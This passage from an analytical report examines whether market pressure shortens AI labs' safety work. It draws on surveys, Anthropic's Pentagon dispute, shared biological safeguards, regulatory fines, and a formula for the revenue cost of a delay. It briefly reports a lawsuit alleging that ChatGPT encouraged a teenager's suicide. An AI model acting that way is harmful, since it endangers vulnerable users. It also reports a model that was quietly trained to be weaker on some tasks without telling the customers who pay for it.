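Unhappy employees are more likely to speak out, and surveys could correct for that. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices; 51 of the 92 invited answered. Some 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. Respondents from the labs agreed with the practices more, on average, than the others did. So the people who build these systems mostly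 support safety work, but the survey didn't cover whether their employers had shortened any. An anonymous survey on that question would be cheap and informative.

### When safety pays

One argument against the view that commercial pressure causes harm is that labs have given up money for safety reasons. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district court mostly sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. *The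 Trillion-Dollar Pause* counts these consequences as a real and continuing loss from taking a safety position.

Refusing may have cost Anthropic less than it first appeared. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about five days of revenue at the time. Within days of the dispute, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and its annualized revenue more than doubled by early in the second quarter. Most of that growth came from businesses that wanted coding tools, so it would be wrong to credit the refusal, but the refusal clearly didn't ruin the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public-benefit duty, which would also be a cost of taking such positions.

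Amodei thinks responsible practices can spread through competition, a process he calls the race to the top. When a new employee chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He is describing his own company's strategy and doesn't say how many practices have spread this way.

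One sequence of decisions from 2025 fits his account. In May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards against biological weapons on Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's filters, found that they raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%. Both companies accepted added computing of this kind. OpenAI may have been following its own framework rather than Anthropic's example, but competition didn't stop it from adding the safeguards.

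Some safety measures also serve a lab's commercial interests, which makes its motives harder to judge. Huxiu reports that Anthropic had limited its Fable 5 model's help with frontier AI research without telling users. The company withdrew the hidden restriction on 11 June 2026, and staff later acknowledged that it had trained Fable 5.2 to be weaker at some of this work. Slowing the automation of AI research could make the race safer, but it could also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Customers also pay for a model without knowing which tasks it will do badly.

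Lawsuits have pushed labs towards caution in some cases. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to beat Google. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month later. The family could point to a specific victim and product, whereas a court would find it much harder to trace a pandemic to one chatbot's answers.

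California and the European Union can both fine AI developers, but only the EU's maximum fine is large enough to rival the gain from releasing a model earlier. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.5 billion on its 2026 sales.

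Capital also helps safety work, because labs need money to pay alignment researchers and to buy the expensive computers required to study how their largest models behave. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, according to Ortutay, and investors' enthusiasm makes that stock worth more. But labs don't routinely publish the share of computing they spend on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether safety budgets grow as fast as other spending. The experience of Leike's team shows that promising computing power to safety researchers may not be enough.

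### Linking a decision to a projection

No known document shows a lab weakening a safeguard, shortening a test or dropping a promise because of a market projection. In writing, labs have attributed such decisions to rivals, the limits of testing, or users who liked a product. Projections may still have played a part, since boards discuss them in private and companies have little reason to record such a motive. Court cases may eventually make internal records public.

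The closest public evidence is OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024). The company had originally capped its investors' profits, with anything beyond the cap going to a non-profit. It wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares in return, and it cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that other companies were investing. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. This links a change in its governance to its need for capital, but a profit cap isn't a safety test, and OpenAI based its argument on the cost of building AI rather than on the size of the market. The Delaware attorney general agreed to the new structure on condition that OpenAI's safety committee keep the power to halt a release.

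If a projection does enter a decision about safety, it probably does so through an estimate of what a delay would cost. Suppose that a lab expects revenue R in some later quarter and growth of g a quarter, and that a delay of t quarters moves its whole path of sales back by that time. The loss in that quarter is

loss = R × (1 − (1 + g)^(−t)).

By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If quarterly growth continues at 45%, a six-week delay (about 0.46 of a quarter) would cost about $2.6 billion, or 16% of sales, in a quarter with $16.8 billion of expected revenue. If growth is only 10%, it would cost about $0.7 billion. Neither estimate includes losses from customers who might leave for a rival, and a delay in pretraining might not delay every sale by six weeks. But a manager who expects 45% growth will think six weeks of safety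 work costs almost four times as much as a manager who expects 10%, even if the faster growth never comes.
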